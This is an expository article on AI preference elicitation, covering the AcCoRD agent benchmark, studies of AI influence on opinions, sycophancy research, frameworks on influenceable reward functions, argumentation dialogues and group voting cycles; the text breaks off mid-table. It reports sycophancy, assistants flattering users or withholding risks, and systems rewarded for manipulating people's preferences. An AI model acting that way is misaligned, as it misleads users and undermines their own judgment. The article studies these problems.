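The *AcCoRD* test examines how well agents handle preferences that are missing, flexible or unformed at the start of a task. It has 100 scenarios in online shopping and 100 in travel booking. One shopping scenario, which contains all four cases that the test distinguishes, involves someone with lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity who wants a protein powder for at most $45.

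| Case | In the example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | The powder has to be dairy-free, which the shopper doesn't mention at first | Ask |
| Flexible | The shopper wants a powder without genetically modified ingredients, but would be 4/10 satisfied with another | Find out which wishes the shopper would give up if no product meets them all |
| Unachievable | The shopper wants strawberry flavour, which is unavailable, and would settle for vanilla | Discover the problem, explain it and agree on an alternative |
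| Triggered | The shopper wants a pack of 19 servings, but only after the agent mentions that size | Bring up the relevant information |

A language model played the user, revealing an unstated preference only when the agent asked about it and offering a compromise only after the agent reported a difficulty. The agent could take up to 50 actions in the shop or booking system and exchange up to 20 rounds of messages.

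The five models tested were Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, meeting every preference in at most 29% of shopping episodes and 21% of travel episodes. No other model exceeded 26% in shopping or 13% in travel. Models met every preference less often in travel partly because each travel scenario contained about eleven preferences, compared with about five in shopping.

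The next table shows how well the agents satisfied each kind of preference in the tasks they completed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Each range runs from the worst model's score to the best model's, both with the standard prompt.

| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
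| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent earns some credit even when it fails to meet them. For unachievable preferences, the agent earns full credit if it meets the user's fallback preference.

In shopping, the agents did far worse on triggered preferences than on any other kind. In travel, they did about as well on triggered preferences as on unachievable ones. DeepSeek and Claude did somewhat better on triggered preferences, Llama did worse, and the two GPT models did about the same on both. The size of the selection probably explains much of the difference between shopping and travel. In travel, an agent chooses from about 14 flights or hotels, so it can read and mention the details of many of them. Only one of these options meets all the user's preferences, so an agent that picks it for other reasons also satisfies the triggered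 preference by luck. An agent is unlikely to do either in a shop with 1.2 million products. However, the shopping result is based on only about 35 triggered preferences across the 100 scenarios.

### Why a direct question doesn't help

Asking "Is there anything else you want?" works for unstated preferences, which the person already has but hasn't mentioned, but not for triggered ones. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes cannot ask for them and will truthfully answer no. The runner would give that answer whether or not they would like the plates once they knew about them, so the agent learns nothing about this preference, and the question's value of information for it is zero.

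The agent can introduce a feature by asking "Would you like a carbon-fibre plate?" or by showing a shoe that has one. Either way, it has to decide which features to bring up, since a product may have dozens. It can use the same reasoning as for questions. If discovering a new preference would improve the purchase by 2 points, and reading about a feature is a burden of 0.1 points, the feature is worth mentioning when there is more than a 5% chance that the person will care about it. Showing two or three contrasting products can introduce many features at once. Lin and colleagues had a similar reason for giving users concrete itineraries to react to in their city-planning task.

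*AcCoRD* tried a different remedy. Before every action, a modified prompt made the model consider whether it was still unsure about any preference and declare whether it should raise the matter with the user. This did not consistently improve results. The overall score, which combines finishing the task with satisfying the user, rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for GPT-5.1 in shopping but fell from 0.65 to 0.63 in travel. DeepSeek asked so many questions that it finished only 57% of its travel bookings, down from 100%, and its score fell from 0.80 to 0.44. Claude's average number of messages per travel task rose from 4.5 to 7.5, with almost no effect on its score.

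This is unsurprising for triggered preferences, because the prompt made models look for gaps in what the user had told them, and nothing in the conversation points to a preference that doesn't exist yet. To find it, the agent has to look at the products and identify features the user might not know about. GPT-5.1's score on triggered preferences in shopping rose from 0.18 to 0.30 with the new prompt, but there were so few cases that this amounts to about four preferences.

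The test also simplifies how such preferences arise. The simulated shopper is instructed from the start to want 19 servings and conceals this until the agent mentions that size, so the agent has one right answer to uncover. A real shopper might react differently if the agent described the same size as "enough for almost three weeks" rather than "a smaller pack than most", and might not care about size at all if the agent mentioned the price per serving first. An agent that gets better at bringing out triggered preferences also gains more influence over what they turn out to be.

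### How much an AI system can change people's minds

An assistant cannot avoid this influence, because it has to show some options before others and describe them in some way. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting preferences influences how they form. Some of this influence is welcome. For example, a traveller who learns that one connection in ten fails may switch to the direct flight without any change in how much they mind being late. Influence is worrying when it works through means such as flattery, pressure or a one-sided selection of facts.

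In most everyday conversations, nobody has told the model to persuade. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied such conversations in *DeliberationBench*, with 4,088 people in the United States and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals with a model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the rules for chatbots. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes, and 44% of participants said afterwards that the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved in either direction by an average of 0.94 points on US political issues and 1.30 points on chatbots. Some of that movement probably occurred because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice. The shifts were modest compared with those in *The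 Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to persuade. But a view on taxes may be much firmer than a preference for a pack size that someone first heard of a minute ago, so these figures may understate an assistant's influence on a joint decision.

To judge whether the influence was good or bad, the researchers compared it with deliberative polls on the same proposals. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its views before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. The models tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The people who talked about travel showed no sign of this shift, so the discussion of the policies must have caused it. The models had similar influence, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable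 than others. How much people like a model is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects them.

The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but talking to a model left it about the same. Overall, views became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not clearly more so than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the reason may be sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A model that agrees with everyone gives nobody a reason to move towards the other side.

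*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

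In a joint decision, sycophancy can turn a passing remark into a settled preference. Suppose a traveller going to a wedding writes, "I suppose I could change planes." A sycophantic assistant praises the saving and books the ticket without mentioning the risk of missing the wedding, as it should. The traveller may well leave a good rating, since the connection hasn't failed yet. Ratings collected at the end of a conversation will therefore miss much of the harm, and developers who train a model on them may make it more sycophantic. One alternative is a dialogue in which both sides examine the reasons for a choice instead of trying to win agreement.

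### Whose wishes count when wishes change

Even a system that could predict exactly how each of its actions would affect what a person wants would still have to select which wishes to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

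In the standard assistance game, the preferences $\theta$ stay fixed while the machine learns about them. Carroll and colleagues let them change, so the machine's action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ can affect the person's next preferences $\theta_{t+1}$ as well as the next state $s_{t+1}$. The person at one moment may then judge an action quite differently from the same person later, so the total reward depends on who is judging:

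$$U = \sum_t R_{\theta_{\text{judge}}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

A system could evaluate outcomes by the preferences a person has at each moment ($\theta_t$), at the start ($\theta_0$) or at the end ($\theta_H$). Each choice gives the system a different incentive to influence the person.

If each outcome is scored by the preferences the person has at the time, the system can raise its score by making people easier to please. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. The first one the system shows him scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because he believes them by then. Over three steps the total is already −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the best policy under this scoring is to convert him. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective.

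Judging everything by the person's final wishes gives the system even more freedom, although people often do understand their interests better afterwards. A single step is now enough to justify converting Bob, because his original objection is not counted in the total. Training on human ratings resembles this case, as raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this rewards a model for winning raters over by any available means, including flattery and withholding information, which fits the sycophancy that researchers observe.

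Serving only a person's initial wishes can entrench those wishes or change the person by accident, though it seems safer because the system no longer gains by making the person easier to please. If Bob already believed in conspiracies at the start, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he began to have doubts. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new standards.

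Carroll and colleagues examine five further answers, and each runs into difficulty.

| Whose wishes the system serves | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person would have developed without the system | It cannot help people improve on that course, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person's current wishes, as long as the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often it can do little or nothing |
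| The person's current wishes, looking only one step ahead | It becomes less capable, and still uses misleading headlines because they work immediately |
| One set of wishes that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct, and serving it can still change the person |
| Those of every version of the person, acting only if none would be worse off than without the system | Often no action qualifies |

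The last answer is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Let $\pi$ be the system's way of acting and $\pi_0$ the policy of doing nothing. The system may use $\pi$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}[U_\theta(\pi)] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_\theta(\pi_0)] \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ that the person could come to have.}$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other policy is better for every version of the person. This permits influence that all versions agree is good. Tutors and therapists are useful only because of such influence. But in Bob's case, one version objects to any conspiracy content, so the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

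Kanwal and Tran find this too cautious. Doing nothing always passes the test, they argue, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real situations, even though influence is a normal part of life. They propose that a system should try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. If $D(\theta_t, s_t)$ measures this conflict at step $t$, the system must keep the total below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

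$$\sum_t \gamma^t D(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon.$$

Another limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not strongly prefer that things had gone differently.

These two limits would not protect Alice, the user in an example by Carroll and colleagues. Her assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Once she stops worrying, her appetite no longer conflicts with her goals, and she looks back contentedly. Kanwal and Tran also want a limit on manipulation, which would be her only protection. To set it, a designer would need to know which influence is legitimate, which was the original problem. Their framework is a sketch, with no tested way to measure the conflict or choose the tolerance.

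A system could also compromise between a person's past, present and future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should give some weight to each. A system that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to past selves, so it may steer the person away from experiences that help people grow, such as moving abroad or becoming a parent. But giving weight to a future self raises Bob's problem again if the system can influence who the person becomes. People can also disagree about the weights. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the same question for AI companions, which could either satisfy a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit.

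Better mathematics is unlikely to settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers can lead to opposite verdicts if the story behind them changes. The figures for Bob could also describe someone who hates their first swimming lesson and then comes to love swimming, and most people would approve of a friend who talked that person into the lessons. The verdicts differ because of how the change came about and whether it was good for the person, and the reward numbers measure neither. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

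The problem is mild when a decision takes ten minutes and the person's wishes hardly change, but it is serious for an assistant that someone uses every day for years. Such an assistant could at least ask people how they want it to treat a change of mind. When Alice first gives her instruction, it could ask what to do if she later requests fast food: refuse, remind her of the plan and then do as she says, or simply comply. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such a wish, and they suggest adding one. Alice's answer would still reflect what she wanted when she gave it, and she may have recovered from her illness by the time she asks for fast food. A reminder followed by compliance would let her take that into account, whereas an assistant that refused would be assuming that nothing important had changed.

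## Exchanging reasons for and against a choice

An AI system that knows the reason for a preference can tell when the preference no longer applies, as with the employee who avoided late meetings because of the school run. Reasons can also be mistaken or incomplete, so a person and an AI system may reach a better decision by discussing them.

### Inquiry and persuasion

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes that people and AI systems should reason together in inquiry dialogues, especially about decisions with ethical consequences. In an inquiry dialogue, both parties want to find the best answer, whereas in a persuasion dialogue each tries to win the other over. Participants in an inquiry can therefore object to their own arguments and build one argument together, with each supplying premises that the other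 lacks.

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) gives an invented example in which three medical experts discuss a patient with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. A psychologist suspects depression. A hormone specialist replies that the patient has no headaches or back pain, which are common in depression, and that dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease suggest an underactive thyroid. The psychologist accepts that this may be right and proposes blood tests to check. Shaheen and colleagues follow a standard classification in which inquiry establishes whether something is true and deliberation settles what to do. Under this classification, choosing a holiday would count as deliberation, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use "inquiry" for any joint reasoning, including reasoning that ends in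 a decision.

The proposal builds on Modgil's 2017 paper *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, which draws on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They argue that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments. People who reason alone tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They do better in a group, where others look for the flaws, as long as everyone wants the right answer. Modgil also doubts that a machine can learn people's values just by observing and questioning them, as in an assistance game, because people don't always behave ethically and are often unsure what would be right. A discussion could help them work it out, with the machine contributing information and the person contributing values.

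Chatbots don't usually help users examine their reasons for a choice. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how a child could convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. It suggested a strategy without asking why the child wanted the phone or how old the child was. They then instructed language models to play four characters who question the user's assumptions, rebut arguments, suggest alternatives and point out fallacies. When the user said that all their friends had new phones, the characters asked what the old one couldn't do. The paper presents this as a sketch and does not test whether it helps people think. Instructions like these can make a model raise objections, but they don't provide a way to track which objections the user has answered or what follows from those answers.

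### Dubai or Miami

An argument framework provides that record. It is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which, and a program can compute from it which arguments to accept. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the theory in 1995. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of its premises. An attack succeeds unless the person ranks the attacked argument above the attacker, and a successful attack is a defeat:

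$$X \text{ defeats } Y \quad \text{if} \quad X \text{ attacks } Y \text{ and not } X \prec Y,$$

where $X \prec Y$ means that $Y$ ranks strictly above $X$.

The most cautious way to evaluate a framework is to accept every argument that nothing defeats, reject any argument that an accepted one defeats, and then accept any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected. The last two steps repeat until nothing changes, and any remaining arguments are undecided.

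In an example from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, a personal assistant proposes a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami. Both fit the traveller's budget and taste in weather. The traveller can take only one holiday, so the arguments for Dubai and Miami attack each other. If neither argument ranks above the other, each defeats the other and both are undecided.

The traveller then objects that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. This report defeats the argument for Dubai, and nothing defeats the report, so the program accepts the report and rejects Dubai. It then accepts Miami, because the argument for Dubai was the only argument against Miami. The report contains nothing in favour of Miami, but it defends Miami by defeating the argument for Dubai.

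Now suppose the assistant finds a recent independent inspection showing that the report's findings don't apply to this resort. The inspection defeats the report, so Miami is again the only argument against Dubai. The choice between the two cities is then undecided until the traveller states a preference. If the traveller ranks Miami higher, Miami's attack on Dubai succeeds and Dubai's attack on Miami fails.

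| What has happened so far | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant proposes both cities | – | – | Dubai, Miami |
| The traveller cites the labour report | Report, Miami | Dubai | – |
| The assistant cites the inspection | Inspection | Report | Dubai, Miami |
| The traveller ranks Miami higher | Inspection, Miami | Report, Dubai | – |

If the traveller ranks the case for Dubai above concerns about labour conditions, the report cannot defeat that case, even without an inspection. The program works out the consequences of such rankings but cannot supply them, just as a solver cannot supply a person's reward function.

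Unlike a reward function, a framework in this basic form does not assign numerical weights to reasons. It treats an objection about a €10 price difference the same as one about a €1,000 difference, and several weak reasons for Miami cannot add up to outweigh a strong one for Dubai. This suits a traveller who would refuse to support bad labour practices at any price. The numerical methods are better suited to trade-offs between money and comfort.

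### Critical questions and missing premises

To take part in such a dialogue, an assistant has to recognise arguments and find possible objections. Philosophers of argument have catalogued common patterns of reasoning, called argument schemes. One scheme for arguing about actions has the form "in circumstances $S$, doing $A$ will achieve goal $G$ and so promote value $V$". In the case for Dubai, $S$ includes the traveller's budget and taste in weather, $A$ is spending the week in Dubai, $G$ is going on holiday and $V$ is pleasure.

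Each scheme has critical questions, which indicate where an argument of that kind could fail. The scheme for actions has sixteen. One is whether the circumstances are as described, and checking this would reveal an outdated budget. Another is whether the action would harm some other value, and the labour report is an answer to that question. The report also follows its own scheme, the argument from expert opinion, which has further critical questions, such as whether the source is an expert on the matter.

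People rarely state their arguments in full. If the traveller had said "Dubai has unethical labour practices" without mentioning Amnesty International, the objection would have lacked its supporting premise. Logicians call such an incomplete argument an enthymeme. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the assistant to ask for the missing premise or look for it, and until one of the parties supplies it, the objection does not defeat the case for Dubai.

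That rule is reasonable for a claim about labour practices, which could be false, but it would be odd to demand evidence from someone who says they dislike the heat. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues do want the assistant to question some preferences. In their example about abortion law, a user argues from the right to life, and the assistant points out a conflict with a woman's right to choose. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence. The user's conclusion is then accepted, but if the assistant asks why, it loses that status until the user gives a reason. The researchers recognise that such conflicts between rights may have no resolution, in which case their assistant would bring in evidence about consequences. For an everyday choice, the assistant needs to know when to stop asking for reasons. Someone choosing a holiday may have no further reason for preferring the sea to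 the mountains, and refusing to accept the preference without one would prevent a decision.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues specify that the assistant should explore the possible positions, not talk the user into one. The user may still change their mind, for instance after the assistant points out a contradiction between two of their views. But an assistant could steer the user by asking hard questions only about the options it rates poorly. Even if each question were legitimate, together they would amount to persuasion. An inquiry therefore requires even-handed questioning as well as valid arguments.

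### What the logic could guarantee

An advantage of formal dialogues is that researchers can prove things about them. Let $B$ be all the statements that the parties have asserted. The aim is a dialogue system in which, for any claim $\alpha$ that someone puts forward,

$$\text{the dialogue establishes } \alpha \iff \alpha \text{ is the conclusion of an accepted argument built from } B.$$

Soundness means that every conclusion the dialogue establishes follows from the two parties' statements. It would rule out choosing Miami because of an objection that the assistant had already rebutted. Completeness means that the dialogue establishes every conclusion that follows from those statements. It would rule out leaving the choice open when the parties have said enough to settle it.

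The guarantee assumes that participants are honest and that they put forward every relevant argument the rules allow. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable for people who share the aim of finding the best answer. Honesty may be a reasonable assumption, but few travellers would want to go through sixteen critical questions for each resort, plus the questions each answer invites. The researchers themselves want the assistant to choose strategically what to raise next, which implies leaving some arguments out. As with clarifying questions, the assistant could safely skip arguments that cannot affect the result, such as a second objection to Dubai while the first still stands. If it skips anything else to save time, the guarantee no longer holds.

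The guarantee also covers only what follows from the statements, which may be false or incomplete. If the traveller chooses a week in hurricane season and nobody mentions the risk, the holiday can go badly even if the dialogue contains no logical errors. A stronger version of the guarantee takes into account everything either party believes, whether or not they have said it. Under that version, an assistant that knew about the hurricane season would have to mention it.

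Shaheen and colleagues describe a system by Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter in which two programs build an argument together while keeping a list of the premises they still have to prove. Black and Hunter proved that the system is sound and complete. Other researchers have proved the same for inquiry dialogues with unstated premises.

There is no such proof for dialogues in which people also argue about their preferences, although shared decisions often depend on them. In the holiday example, the traveller might defend ranking Miami higher by pointing to the shorter flight, and the assistant might reply that the Dubai flight is more comfortable. Modgil reports a model in which an argument for a preference cancels an attack, but the model's correspondence with the underlying logic was only a conjecture. In 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues still listed the proof as future work.

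Several of their other requirements were unmet. General argument schemes are often too vague to guide a real discussion. A system that helped clinicians discuss organ transplants needed schemes written specifically for medical safety, and the researchers were still compiling a similar set for ethics from debates on the website Kialo. Formal models could represent the discovery that someone's premises contradict each other, but not how that person then changes their beliefs. Language models confused similar schemes, as human annotators do, and had trouble identifying which critical question an argument answered.

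### Decisions a person can contest

Language models have improved since then and can now defend their conclusions fairly well under questioning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. After each verdict, another model identified the main argument scheme, adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma and put them to the model under test. Two judge models then scored whether the claims in the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient. All nine models scored well above the minimum on each criterion.

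But a good defence doesn't show that the model reached its verdict for the reasons it gave. Henselmans and colleagues compared each justification with the reasoning the model had produced before its verdict, except for GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is encrypted. For every other model, the two used different schemes on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Some of these differences may be classification errors, because a single model labelled all the schemes and similar ones are hard to tell apart. Still, if a model's stated reasons didn't produce its recommendation, a person could refute them all without giving the model a reason to change it.

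*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that computes the recommendation from the reasons the person sees. A language model reads the relevant documents and proposes arguments and attacks between them, each linked to the passage it came from. A separate program, the solver, works out which arguments to accept. The person can add or remove arguments or change their strength, and the solver recomputes the result. This makes the decision contestable, because challenging a reason can change the outcome.

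In one of their examples, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a certain condition and the drug treats it effectively. The doctor adds that the patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe, which defeats one of the supporting arguments, and the solver may now recommend looking for an alternative. In another, the system argues against a treatment because of a possible interaction, and the doctor replies that the patient's genetic profile reduces the risk. With an ordinary explanation, the doctor could only accept or reject the whole recommendation.

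The full design is still a proposal. Early prototypes such as Argumentative LLMs and ArgRAG mainly check factual claims against evidence. They use language models to build argument frameworks with numerical strengths, and a solver then computes the verdict. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that these prototypes work only in constrained settings. Numerical strengths help because a basic framework has no amounts, but they also add numbers that the system can get wrong.

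The solver's conclusions are guaranteed to follow from the framework it receives, but they can still be wrong if the language model mistranslated what people said. If the language model failed to record that the inspection attacks the labour report, the solver would reject Dubai without indicating any uncertainty. Something similar happened in the MeetMate scheduling study, where a solver enforced a reversed inequality.

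Such errors can be subtle. In the drug example, Vasileiou and colleagues have the safety concern attack the argument that the drug treats the condition effectively. But a drug can be effective and still be unsafe for a particular patient, so the concern is an objection to prescribing it. The recommendation changes either way, but if the doctor then argued for a much lower dose that would be safe, the system would need the effectiveness argument it had already rejected.

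Small error rates also add up. If a decision depends on ten arguments and attacks, and the model translates each correctly 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), assuming the errors are independent. Some errors will make no difference, but a single missed objection can reverse the result. Vasileiou and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on the separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when they did them in sequence.

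The solver still ensures that the recommendation follows from the displayed arguments, so a person who finds a mistake can correct it and see the effect. The links to source passages make invented arguments easier to detect. The links help less with omissions, because a doctor will notice a missing safety concern only if they already know about it. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether people would find and correct mistakes in practice, and whether checking the arguments would take longer than making the decision alone.

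### Discussing a decision with an AI

Experiments with simpler systems give some idea of what happens when people and AI systems discuss their reasons. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called Deliberative AI and tested it on graduate admissions. Participants read an applicant's profile, with details such as grades, test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters, and predicted whether an American university would admit the applicant.

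The participant first estimates how much each detail raises or lowers the applicant's chances. A prediction model then reveals its own estimates, and the two discuss where they differ. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, handles the conversation, using evidence from the prediction model and its training data. Both sides can revise their estimates. For any one detail, the AI's new estimate is a weighted average,

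$$O_{\text{new}} = \frac{(1-u)\,O_{\text{AI}} + s\,O_{\text{person}}}{(1-u) + s},$$

where $u$ is the prediction model's uncertainty and $s$ is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. The language model scores the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic.

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 13 percentage points, while the participant thinks they lower it by 5. If $u$ is 0.2 and the participant makes a strong argument ($s = 0.8$), the AI's estimate falls to 4. With a weak argument ($s = 0.2$), it falls only to 9.4. The rule makes the AI responsive to arguments, but it produces a compromise even when one side is right, and a well-written false argument could score highly. Thirteen participants were unsure why or how the AI had changed its estimate.

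The experiment had 153 participants, each of whom judged four applicants. Fifty-four participants worked alone. Another 51 used the usual form of explainable AI, in which they made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and how much each detail contributed to it, and then made a final decision. The remaining 48 used Deliberative AI. The researchers deliberately chose cases that were hard for both people and the AI. The prediction model was right about 80% of the time in general but only about 50% on these cases.

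| | Explainable AI | Deliberative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Over-reliance: followed the AI when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Under-reliance: rejected the AI when it was right | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Deliberative AI led to significantly better decisions and significantly less over-reliance than explainable AI, while the small difference in under-reliance could be due to chance. However, people using Deliberative AI took about ten times as long on each decision as people working alone, whose median was 23 seconds, and were not significantly more accurate.

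The gain over explainable AI came from relying less on an adviser that was wrong half the time. To see how this might change with a better adviser, let $p$ be the probability that the AI is right. A person's accuracy is then

$$p\,(1 - \text{under-reliance}) + (1-p)\,(1 - \text{over-reliance}).$$

With $p = 0.5$, this gives 53% for explainable AI and 60.5% for Deliberative AI, close to the measured results. If people kept following and rejecting advice at the same rates when the AI was right 80% of the time, the figures would be 64% and 65%, well below the 80% they could achieve by always following the AI. This is only a rough guide because reliance would probably change with a better adviser, but it shows why the result may not carry over to easier cases. Ma and colleagues give the same warning.

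Discussion did help 15 of the 48 participants identify biases in the AI's opinions. The prediction model added 11 percentage points to an applicant's chances for coming from the United States and subtracted 4 for coming from Asia. One participant asked why an engineering degree and Asian origin counted against an applicant. Forty-three participants thought the discussion had helped them make better-informed decisions, but 15 complained that the AI relied too much on data and too little on logic, and 10 said it ignored their reasoning.

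It is unclear how much of the benefit came from exchanging reasons, because Deliberative AI also provided statistics about other applicants that the explainable AI did not. The participants had been admitted to graduate programmes themselves but were not admissions officers. In pilot sessions with eight or ten applicants, people largely stopped discussing after three or four, so this kind of dialogue is better suited to occasional important decisions than to routine ones. The task also had a correct answer that did not depend on what the participant wanted, so it tests whether discussion helps people correct an AI's mistakes, but not whether it helps an AI learn someone's preferences.

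### Asking people for their reasons

In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) studied decisions that do depend on what the person wants. An assistant helped 62 participants think through a major life decision they were in the middle of making. It sorted their thoughts into three categories: feelings and values, practical constraints and other people's opinions, and past experience. It counted the thoughts in each category and how often the person had expanded on them. It normally steered the conversation towards the category with the lowest total, on the assumption that the person had neglected it.

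In this study, the assistant paused to describe the imbalance, asked whether the person recognised it and why it might be there, and let them choose what to discuss next. In 28% of the 232 cases where this happened, people said they were deliberately concentrating on what mattered most. In 20%, they identified a psychological tendency, such as rationalising negative emotions instead of facing them. Another 14% named an emotion, such as guilt, and 7% had no explanation. In one group of 19 cases that looked alike to the assistant, people gave, between them, eight of the nine kinds of reason the researchers identified.

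In only 45.3% of cases, people chose the direction the assistant would have taken. An assistant that only counts topics cannot distinguish someone who talks mainly about their feelings because they consider them decisive from someone who is avoiding the subject of money, and the two may need different next questions.

The experiment does not show that asking led to better decisions, because no group used an assistant that steered without asking. When people continued the conversation, they moved away from the dominant category 74% of the time, but they would have done so about 67% of the time by choosing among the three categories at random. The explanations may also be rationalisations, as Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge. People do not always know why they think as they do, and their stated reasons can be as incomplete as a language model's.

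*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar conversations for apps that help people exercise or eat well. In one example, a user called John tells the app that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The app asks whether he has lost motivation, and he explains that he wants more variety and would like to add swimming. Skipped sessions alone would not have shown whether to reduce the amount of exercise or change the type. Past behaviour is an especially poor guide for such apps, because people use them to change how they behave.

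The researchers showed 13 people in two focus groups scripted conversations between a fictional user and an app, covering six situations. Participants wanted explanations and alternatives, and they disliked wording that sounded like a judgement, such as calling a meal unhealthy. They often reacted badly when the app moved from the immediate problem to the user's general values. One participant didn't see the point when the app ended a conversation by asking whether convenience was also important, so that it could record the answer. Another said that being asked to weigh health against comfort would make them feel guilty. The participants were reacting to someone else's conversations, and people might respond differently to an app they had chosen for themselves.

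Participants also asked why the app couldn't learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest there is a trade-off between privacy, effort and correctness. An app that tracks everything intrudes on the user's privacy, one that asks about everything takes up their time, and one that does neither will often be wrong. Participants disagreed about how much tracking and questioning they would accept.

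An assistant may avoid some of the discomfort by asking about a particular choice. "Why Miami?" is easier to answer than "How important is fairness to you?", and the answer can reveal the same value. The assistant could also explain why it wants to know, for example to leave out resorts with similar labour problems next time.

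## Decisions that affect several people

An assistant may learn exactly what each member of a group wants and still be unable to say what the group should do. Lin and colleagues had an assistant arrange flights for two friends, and they used a fixed formula to combine both travellers' interests into one score. Real groups rarely have such a formula, and their members may disagree about what it should be.

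### Three friends and three cities

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are planning a holiday together, and each has given the assistant an honest ranking of three cities.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rome | Oslo | Lima |
| Ben | Oslo | Lima | Rome |
| Chloe | Lima | Rome | Oslo |

Ana and Chloe prefer Rome to Oslo, Ana and Ben prefer Oslo to Lima, and Ben and Chloe prefer Lima to Rome. Every city loses to another by two votes to one, so following the majority gives no answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such voting cycles in 1785. Asking for the rankings again would not help, because the assistant already knows them.

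The assistant could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining city. If it starts with Rome against Oslo, Rome wins but then loses to Lima, so the group goes to Lima. If it starts with Oslo against Lima, the group goes to Rome, and if it starts with Lima against Rome, the group goes to Oslo. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the destination. An assistant that puts proposals to a group one at a time has the same power, even if nobody intended it.

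It could also ask how much each friend would like each city, from 0 to 10.

| | Rome | Oslo | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 1 |
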